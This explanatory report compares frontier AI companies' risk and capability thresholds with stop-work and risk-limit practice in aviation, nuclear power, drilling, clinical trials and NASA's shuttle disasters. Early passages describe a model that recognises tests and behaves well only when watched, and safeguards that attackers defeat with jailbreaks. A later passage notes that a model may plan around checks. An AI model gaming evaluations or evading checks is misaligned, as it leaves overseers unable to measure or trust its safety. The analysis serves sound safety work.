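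Aircraft makers can't confirm a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by testing either. They would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of continuous flying. Instead, they calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough for engineers to measure. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup once in 10,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

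AI developers also put one safeguard behind another, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a classifier that blocks them. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the classifier too. Two safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of attacks let through 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if they fail on the same attacks.

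Even the 3/n bound depends on the tests resembling real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they have 10,000 results but perhaps not many more than 100 independent trials, which would move the bound from 3 in 10,000 towards 3 in 100. The bound also may not hold after the model is updated, because the clean results came from the old version.

If a model can recognise tests, the calculated bound on its failure rate can be meaningless. A model that fails on one real task in 1,000 but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test would pass all 10,000 tests and then fail 100,000 times a day across 100 million daily tasks. Running a million tests would lower the bound without changing the real failure rate.

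Attackers weaken the bound because they search for the rare request that works, then repeat or share it, rather than choosing requests at random. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a million tasks may work nearly every time for somebody who knows about it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack released models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30, and a patient attacker can try more than 30 times.

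### Why AI companies set limits on ability

Most AI companies do not state an acceptable probability of harm. They use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to give a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the harm itself. For example, the FAA limits how often an airliner's systems may fail catastrophically.

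A model's capability is only one part of the risk it poses. Imagine that 100 people a year try to use a model for a major attack. The safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and the model's help turns failure into success for 1 per cent of the rest. The model then causes 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. A capability test helps estimate only that last 1 per cent. If twice as many people tried, the risk would double, but the model's test score would stay the same.

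Companies pay little attention to these changes in the outside world, such as more skilled attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Ten scored 10 per cent or less on tracking such changes.

Companies use capability thresholds mainly because they can test abilities before a release. Aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates from decades of records on pumps and valves, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A less creditable reason may be that a company that published the chance of mass death it was willing to accept would have to defend that figure in public and perhaps in court. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability,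 though they regard this as part of the purpose of such commitments.

### Should companies state the risk they accept?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. It would then work out which abilities could bring the risk to that level, and use those as its capability thresholds when it decides about a release. The NRC's staff do something similar when they judge a reactor by the chance of core damage, which is easier to estimate than deaths.

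The strongest reason for a company to state how much risk it will accept is that outsiders need this to judge its capability thresholds. If a company says it will add safeguards once a model can do a certain thing, outsiders can't tell whether that point is cautious or reckless unless they know what risk the company was trying to avoid. A stated limit also lets them notice if the company later relaxes it, and helps the company compare dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on preventing a small risk of cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological one.

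Critics object that nobody can estimate the probabilities. In the example of one attack a century, if each of the three figures might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anything from ten attacks a year to one in 100,000 years. The errors would probably partly cancel, but a company with a limit of one attack per thousand years still could not tell whether its model met that limit. It could also adjust its guesses until the model passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, and that the lack of historical data is especially a problem for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction.

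Nuclear engineers had the same argument in the 1970s. Norman Rasmussen led the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had been much better at finding the ways a reactor could fail than at calculating the overall risk. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when regulators worried mostly about large pipes bursting, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening.

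Some AI researchers have started doing the same kind of work. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each one. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. This method can show which step matters most even when the total risk is very uncertain.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use an estimated probability as the pass mark for a release. It is much weaker against the proposal of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who agree that the estimates are unreliable and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A company that declines to give a number still makes a judgement about risk, because releasing a model means deciding that the risk is low enough. A rough estimate can also be enough to tell whether more testing is worth the delay.

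### The limits companies have published

None of the 12 companies Stelling and colleagues reviewed had stated a limit that combined a harm's severity with its probability, though several described the severity. OpenAI defined harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it set no equivalent limit for loss of control. Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly set no acceptable level of risk from models whose aims conflict with their developers'.

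OpenAI's definition sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may be. If we scaled HSE's limit for a 50-death accident in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident killing 5,000 people would have to be less likely than 1 in 500,000 a year. HSE designed its limit for industrial sites, so the result doesn't apply directly to an AI company, but a complete limit would need to include a maximum probability.

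The companies were vague about safeguards too. None had set a measurable standard, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a safeguard may succeed. Some of their capability thresholds were more exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, for example, was a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A threshold also needs a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities and users may find ways to strengthen it later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to include a margin for such errors and for safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies often omit the margin.

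Some companies assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. This makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found marginal risk clauses in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released something equally dangerous without them. But this approach allows the total risk to rise gradually. If ten successive releases each add 10 per cent to the existing risk, the total grows to 2.6 times its original level, even though each company can say that it added little.

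The companies chose all these limits themselves, and none of them documented how. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and the best, Google DeepMind, scored 10 per cent. A company that sets its own limits can also change them. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI left outsiders no way to tell whether it removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them or for other reasons.

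SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, so a careful company that publishes little will score worse than a careless one with a good policy. SaferAI also marked the policies against its own model of good risk management, and it had helped write the policy that came third, from the Emirati company G42. It assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Ziosi and colleagues likewise concluded that capability thresholds are poorly connected to actual harm, but the two reviews are not fully independent because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both. The finding that no company stated a probability is the most solid, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

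In aviation, the FAA sets the limit rather than the companies. At Canvey Island, ministers decided after a debate in Parliament how much risk people living nearby should bear. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds for AI too, because the public bears much of the harm. So far, lawmakers have mostly told companies to set their own limits. The European code, for example, requires each company to define the risk it considers acceptable. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a company can make one harder to prove by keeping its limits vague.

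## How do hazardous industries give people the power to stop?

Somebody has to halt work when it starts to go wrong, because a limit on acceptable failures does nothing by itself. Industries that deal with physical danger have had decades to decide who that should be. Their procedures differ in who may stop the work, how sure that person has to be, how long the stop lasts, who restarts the work, and what happens to someone who stopped it when nothing was wrong.

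### Stops open to anyone

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault pulls a cord beside the line. This lights a lamp on a signboard called an andon, and a team leader hurries over to help. The line keeps moving and halts only if it reaches a fixed position, the end of one complete job, before they have dealt with the fault. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota delays the halt to give the leader time to solve the problem and to keep the stations in step if the line does stop.

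The delay before the line stops is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *Toyota Way Fieldbook*, as summarised by Lean Blog (2026). If the leader fixes the fault in that time and pulls the cord again, the line never stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore exaggerate a little when they write that any worker can pull the cord and stop the whole factory. A reader's comment on Toyota UK's *Andon* page quotes Toyota's Kentucky plant describing the cord as more of an alert than a way to stop the line.

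Suppose 500 workers each pull the cord once in an eight-hour shift. If every pull stopped the line for 30 seconds, the factory would lose more than four hours, or over half the shift. If team leaders fix 95 per cent of the faults before the line stops, it stops 25 times and the factory loses about 13 minutes. Toyota can let everyone pull the cord on a mere suspicion because a mistaken pull loses almost no production time. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a factory in Japan where workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. The system needs enough team leaders for one to be free whenever somebody pulls, and the factory had about one for every eight workers.

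Installing a cord isn't enough to get workers to use it. Ford put Toyota's system into a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, after spending a couple of years preparing with former Toyota staff and training team leaders to respond. The procedure was much the same as Toyota's, but workers pulled the cord only about twice a week, according to Lean Blog (2007).

Since 2013, US rules for offshore drilling have required companies to give everyone on board the authority to stop work if there is imminent danger. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines this as anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Anyone who receives the order must obey at once. The person in charge of the job then makes sure it stops in an orderly way, because abandoning a task halfway can also be dangerous.

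After a stop, work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed or never existed. Every rig must have one such person, and everyone on board must know who it is, even when the responsibility passes to someone else. The company must record the decision to resume in writing, but neither the worker who called the stop nor anyone outside the company has to agree to it. The rules forbid reprisals against that worker, and companies must teach the procedure to new arrivals and review it in safety meetings.

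The US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear weapons sites and research laboratories, distinguishes refusing a task from stopping work, according to FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*. Workers may refuse a task if it seems to pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to them and there is no time to go through the normal channels. They may stop work if they find that employees face an imminent danger or another serious hazard, but they must do so in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's procedures. That condition gives a manager some room to decide afterwards that a stop was unjustified.

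The Department of Energy tells workers about both rights on its poster *Job safety and health* (2024). The Department of Energy (2015) also requires managers to let workers report hazards without reprisal and to respond promptly to their reports. In 2010 it rejected a petition for further rules on raising safety concerns, saying in the Federal Register (2010) that existing rules gave employees enough protection. Individual sites can go further than the federal rule. Jefferson Lab, one of the department's laboratories, lets people stop work when conditions merely "appear to pose a hazard" (*Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program*).

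*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes operations on two US aircraft carriers, observed under four captains, as part of research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck, where there may be no time to consult anybody, has the authority to suspend flight operations immediately, and a duty to do so when the circumstances call for it. Officers may later review or criticise the decision, but they do not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. An aircraft that can't land because of a false alarm usually flies round and tries again.

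This authority is useful partly because so many people are watching. Before each landing, crews set four machines that catch the aircraft with cables, and up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as they report the settings. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole US fleet had made only six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million. They could not show how much of this safety came from the right to stop, since the sailors also trained constantly and checked one another's work.

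The flight deck was not typical of the Navy either. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on such organisations, cautions that the early researchers studied particular units, not necessarily representative of the whole organisation. The ship's navigation bridge ran on more formal rules, although Roberts thought it would benefit from the flight deck's rules. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy as a whole a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship was unready for deployment until the situation was "far into the red zone". A sailor could halt flying for a few minutes without asking anyone, but keeping a carrier in port was much harder.

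### Stops held by named posts

Some dangers are visible only to specialists. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and each answers "go" or "no-go". One no-go holds the countdown even if everyone else is ready, so, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the person who objects doesn't have to win an argument.

Engineers decide in advance much of what counts as evidence for stopping, by writing down limits for conditions such as wind, temperature and tank pressure. NASA built planned holds into the countdown of the space shuttle, the last of them nine minutes before liftoff, and polled the team before it restarted the clock. If engineers solved a problem quickly, a no-go meant a delay of only minutes. But a rocket can reach its intended orbit only if it leaves within a certain period, called the launch window. If the problem outlasted the window, the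 launch director called off the attempt and the team tried again a day or more later.

The poll also makes it easier to object, because a launch engineer who answers "no-go" is replying to a question that everyone has to answer, while a sailor who suspends flight operations has to interrupt. But engineers can still be pressured before they answer.

Nuclear power stations make it much easier to shut a reactor down than to raise its power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, describes typical practice. An operator who wants to change the reactor's power needs a supervisor's approval, a check by another licensed operator and direct oversight by a senior one. In an emergency, any licensed operator is expected to act alone and, if necessary, scram the reactor, which shuts it down within seconds.

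Operators can stop before they have diagnosed the problem. They are supposed to stop any procedure they do not understand, and to work through the response to an unexpected alarm even if it clears by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, applies the same principle to the whole plant. Staff who do not understand the plant's condition should bring it to a safe state without delay.

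Some shutdowns are compulsory. Operating rules that the NRC published in 1980 apply when a plant cannot meet a required condition and no other instruction fits. Operators then have one hour to put the reactor on standby, six more to shut it down and another 30 to cool it, unless they fix the problem first. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, which protects the barriers around its radioactive material, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. Under the rule in the eCFR, the company cannot restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it. After an ordinary shutdown, the plant's managers decide when to restart.

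A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in revenue for each day that a scram, or emergency shutdown, keeps it offline. An operator who worried about the money might wait for better evidence before shutting down, so nuclear guidance tries to remove that worry. The IAEA's *SSG 76* recommends a "no blame" culture and puts safety ahead of production targets and schedules. US regulations also protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

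### Stops fixed in advance

Stock exchanges use automatic halts, so stopping trading in a crisis doesn't depend on anyone's courage. A presidential task force recommended these halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Under the current US rules, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20 per cent fall at any time stops trading for the rest of the day. Trading restarts at a set time, so nobody has to argue that it is safe to resume. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

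Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges made this decision while everyone was calm. They also warn that a rule of this kind still depends on the judgement of the people who choose the trigger and check whether it has been met. The choice of trigger proved important in January 2016, when China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The two triggers were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before a second one stopped them from selling that day. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

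Clinical trials combine rules fixed in advance with a committee's judgement. In a typical large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug and who is receiving a placebo. A monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results as they come in. It can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to settle the question. The organisation that runs the trial makes the final decision, but seldom rejects the board's advice. Board members should have no financial stake in the result, and they deliberate in private.

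Looking at the results repeatedly creates a statistical problem. Imagine a trial with 2,000 patients, half of them on a drug that has no effect on deaths, in which about one patient in ten dies. The two groups will still rarely have exactly the same number of deaths. Researchers commonly report an effect if luck alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If they look only once, at the end, they have a 5 per cent chance of a false finding.

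If the board looks five times and applies the 5 per cent test each time, the probability of at least one false finding is about 14 per cent. This is lower than the 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) for five separate trials because each look includes all the patients from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated this in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With 20 looks, the probability rises to about 25 per cent.

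Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). Statisticians measure a difference by dividing it by the size of difference that luck typically produces, and call the result z. The usual 5 per cent test requires z to be at least 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look number k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

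The board therefore needs a z of 4.56 at the first look, 3.23 at the second, and 2.04 at the last. These thresholds bring the chance of a false finding across all five looks back to 5 per cent. The table shows how they affect the imaginary trial.

| Look | Patients so far | Difference in deaths needed, usual 5% test | Difference needed, O'Brien-Fleming | Chance of reaching the O'Brien-Fleming boundary by luck at this look |
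|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12 | 28 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 17 | 28 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 21 | 28 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 24 | 28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 27 | 28 | 1 in 24 |

The boundary is the same gap of 28 deaths at every look. That is only slightly more than the usual test requires at the end of the trial, but more than twice what it requires at the start, when a few chance deaths can make a useless drug look good or bad. The researchers can therefore look early while giving up very little at the final look.

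This protects the trial against false alarms but makes it slower to react to real effects. A gap of 20 deaths at the first look would not reach the boundary, even if the drug were killing people. Boards therefore often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and treat the boundaries as guidance. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in the late 1980s, shows why someone has to look at the results before a trial ends. It tested three drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, and many doctors assumed the drugs would save lives. In April 1989 the trial stopped two of them, encainide and flecainide, on its board's recommendation. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

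A trial can also pause on much weaker evidence while people investigate whether the treatment is dangerous. AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide on 6 September 2020 because one British volunteer had an unexplained illness. The British trial resumed six days later, after the UK medicines regulator agreed. The American trial resumed on 23 October, nearly seven weeks after the pause, when the US regulator allowed it.

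### Who may stop and who restarts

Most of these industries give short, cheap stops to many people and require more senior agreement for a long stop or a restart.

| Arrangement | Who can stop | How long the stop lasts | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any worker | Usually no stop at all, otherwise often minutes | The team leader |
| Carrier flight deck | Any sailor on the deck | Often minutes | The officer in charge of flying |
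| Offshore drilling | Anyone on board | Until the danger has passed | The person with ultimate work authority |
| Launch poll | Any station polled | Minutes, or a day or more if the window closes | The launch director |
| Reactor | Any licensed operator | Hours or days, sometimes much longer | The plant's managers, or the NRC if the reactor exceeded a safety limit |
| Circuit breaker | Nobody, since it is automatic | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Nobody, since the time is fixed |
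| Clinical trial | The organisation running it, usually on its board's advice | Weeks for a pause, otherwise permanent | The organisation, often with a regulator's consent |

The person closest to the work often sees a danger first but may know little about the wider consequences of stopping. A short stop gives people who understand those consequences time to contribute before anyone makes a more disruptive decision. The industry can also accept weak evidence for a short stop, because a false alarm ends as soon as somebody has checked it.

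The reactor is an exception, since one operator can order a very expensive stop. Operators have this power because waiting for a manager could cost far more. The cost of a stop therefore matters less than how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a few minutes' delay in a real emergency. The circuit breaker is also an exception, since trading restarts without a senior person's approval. Exchanges can allow this because trading stops again if prices keep falling to the next trigger.

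Restarts need more care because the people who want to resume are often the ones losing money. On an oil rig, someone working for the operation still decides whether to resume. After a reactor breaches a safety limit, the regulator decides. Regulators also hold some of the strongest powers in bank supervision.

### How far a model release resembles these settings

An internal test run is the part of AI development most like an assembly line. Stopping one usually does little harm, and the company can restart it, so it could let many employees stop a run on weak evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts already works somewhat like Toyota's cord. But a team leader at Toyota can usually see the fault, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the June 2026 alert even after investigating it. A company that copies the cord also needs people who are free to respond and able to understand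 the problem.

The release itself is more like a rocket countdown. Waiting delays the release, but a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, just as NASA couldn't recall a rocket. A company could easily poll the teams responsible for cybersecurity, biological risks and safeguards. But NASA's engineers compare measurements with written limits, while AI companies have set few measurable standards for their safeguards. An AI team may have to answer "no-go" based on a feeling, as some of OpenAI's testers would have had to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o. AI releases also have no launch window set by physics, so a company can nearly always delay by another week, though it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

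Stop-work rules would need changes to fit a model release well. They deal with imminent danger that a worker can often see, usually to people at the site. An employee who fears that a model will help someone build a weapon next year is worried about strangers and an event that may never happen. Even if the fear was reasonable, they would struggle to show that the danger was imminent. By the time it was, the model might have been in use for months.

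Clinical trials are a better guide to slow or uncertain harm, especially when a company releases a model to a few users first and then to more. The company could decide beforehand how often to review the evidence and what result would stop the expansion. However, it often lacks a comparison as good as a trial's placebo group. It can give some users the old model and others the new one, which would help detect flattery, but not a rare attack that harms people who use neither model.

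Companies also need rules about repeated testing because, unlike medical researchers, they are tempted to keep testing until they find nothing. Suppose a test has an 80 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model, and a company runs it up to five times in all, releasing the model the first time it passes. If the results are independent and nobody changes the model between tests, a dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being released. Retesting makes sense after the company has fixed something, but the company should decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what counts as a pass.

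Nuclear operators also have the advantage of knowing what a safe state looks like. A reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown, but engineers know how to cool it. Holding back an AI launch does not produce a safe state in the same way if the company keeps using the model internally.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who collected 50 such mechanisms from other fields, accept that frontier AI strains every one of them in some way. They mention its speed, its spread across borders and the irreversibility of some releases. They also note that a model, unlike factory equipment, may recognise a check and plan around it. Most of the procedures above depend on evidence that stays the same whether or not anyone is running a test, such as the reading on a pressure gauge.

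## Why do people with the power to stop often not use it?

After the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost in 2003, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this account of NASA's safety culture "did not reflect reality". Engineers had worried about the shuttle for much of its flight, but nobody had used that power.

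Because an inquiry starts from a disaster, it can't show how often people stay silent or how often the objections managers ignored were mistaken. But inquiries do record, sometimes hour by hour, who had doubts and why the work went on anyway.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before.

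The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, gas had got past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

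George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but also that he would not launch against it. Thiokol could then have stopped the launch by repeating that recommendation. Instead, its staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the senior manager present then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision to recommend launching.

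Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA found the first recommendation unacceptable and directed the company to reassess its data. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

Lund gave the commission an explanation that doesn't depend on who was right. At every earlier review, he had needed to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. He noticed the reversal only several days later.

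The evidence could not have proved that the Challenger launch would fail. Gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't put a number on his concern. All four earlier launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later estimated that at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch, the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 per cent. The figure is uncertain because it extends a trend far below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. With a risk of that size, whoever has to prove their case will lose the argument, because an engineer can't prove that a launch will fail when it will probably succeed, and a manager can't prove that it is safe.

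NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument. Mulloy regarded it as a technical matter that people at his level had settled, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to tell them about it. At the end of the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

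### Columbia and the missing "requirement"

Film of Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003 showed a large piece of insulating foam hitting the left wing, but nobody could see how much damage it had done. Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take.

On 22 January a manager asked the military to start planning to take pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the request cancelled within 90 minutes. According to the board, she had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the damage, although they had made one of the requests.

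The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing. When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They wanted the pictures to find out whether the wing was badly damaged, but had to show that it was before they could get them.

Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request by another route. Rocha declined, since the same managers would still have to support it.

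Without pictures, the engineers relied on a calculation, though the foam was about 400 times larger than any debris it had been tested on. The calculation predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers believed that it usually overestimated damage and concluded that the shuttle could land safely. They stressed their uncertainty in a briefing. Another manager then summarised their findings at a meeting of Ham's team, which treated the damage as something to repair after the landing. The official minutes left the discussion out. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

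Some managers had also said that nothing could be done even if the wing was damaged. At the board's request, NASA studied the question after the accident. It found that if staff had discovered the damage in the first few days, another shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until 15 February. A rescue would have exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam, and it might have failed. But the managers had dismissed a warning as useless during the flight, when nobody had worked out whether a rescue was possible.

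### Deepwater Horizon and the convenient explanation

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were preparing to leave a well they had finished drilling for BP. They first had to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out, so they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean something was leaking in.

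*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes a pressure test the rig's crew ran on the well. The pressure in the drill pipe rose each time they tried to release it, in the end to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A member of the drilling crew suggested that heavy fluid higher up was pressing on the well and causing a false reading, which he called the "bladder effect". BP's supervisors had the crew repeat the test on a second pipe. Nothing flowed from that pipe for 30 minutes, and they accepted the result, although the first pipe still showed 1,400 pounds. Every expert the commission's investigators met rejected the explanation. Less than two hours after the crew accepted the test, gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

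Company policy gave everyone on the Deepwater Horizon rig the authority to stop work three years before the federal rule on stop-work authority took effect. A colleague recalled that Wyman Wheeler, a senior member of the crew, was convinced something was wrong, but Wheeler's shift ended and someone else took over. A federal investigation team concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout.

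The crew had seen a worrying number, discussed it for some time, and found an explanation that let them continue, so they probably did not think they were ignoring a danger. The right to stop dangerous work doesn't help people who have persuaded themselves that the work is safe.

### Schedules, habits and missing rules

All three groups were short of time. Mulloy complained that Thiokol's new temperature limit might delay the launch until April. The Deepwater Horizon's work was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten launches in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. If the managers had judged the foam a real hazard, they would have had to delay the next launch.

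It is hard to show that a deadline changed a particular decision. Thiokol's senior manager testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Senior NASA managers also denied that there had been undue pressure before the Columbia accident, but their staff said there had been, and the investigation board believed the staff.

Habit may have mattered as much. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the Challenger accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Once engineers had analysed the first damaged O-ring and judged the damage acceptable, the next damaged ring looked normal, and somewhat worse damage looked only slightly abnormal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something that should never happen under their own design. Thiokol's engineers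 had taken part too, so on the evening before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier conclusions.

The official inquiry had described the same pattern. It found that managers had come to accept the seal problems as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals. Mulloy, who had the power to waive it, did so for six launches in a row, and the officials above him didn't know about the restriction or the waivers.

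The same thing happened with foam. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris hit it, but debris hit it on every flight. In October 2002 a piece of foam dented part of a booster. For the first time, NASA did not classify a foam loss of this kind as an anomaly, and it launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before the investigation was due to finish. During Columbia's flight, Ham reread the argument for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an email that the board published.

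Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of disaster as high as one in eight per flight.

The people with doubts also had no written rule to point to. Mulloy was right that NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had no procedure for interpreting the pressure test. So the people with doubts had to win an argument about what the evidence meant, often against more senior people.

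Fear of blame makes it harder to argue for stopping. Members of the space shuttle Columbia's engineering team told the accident investigation board that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46 per cent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

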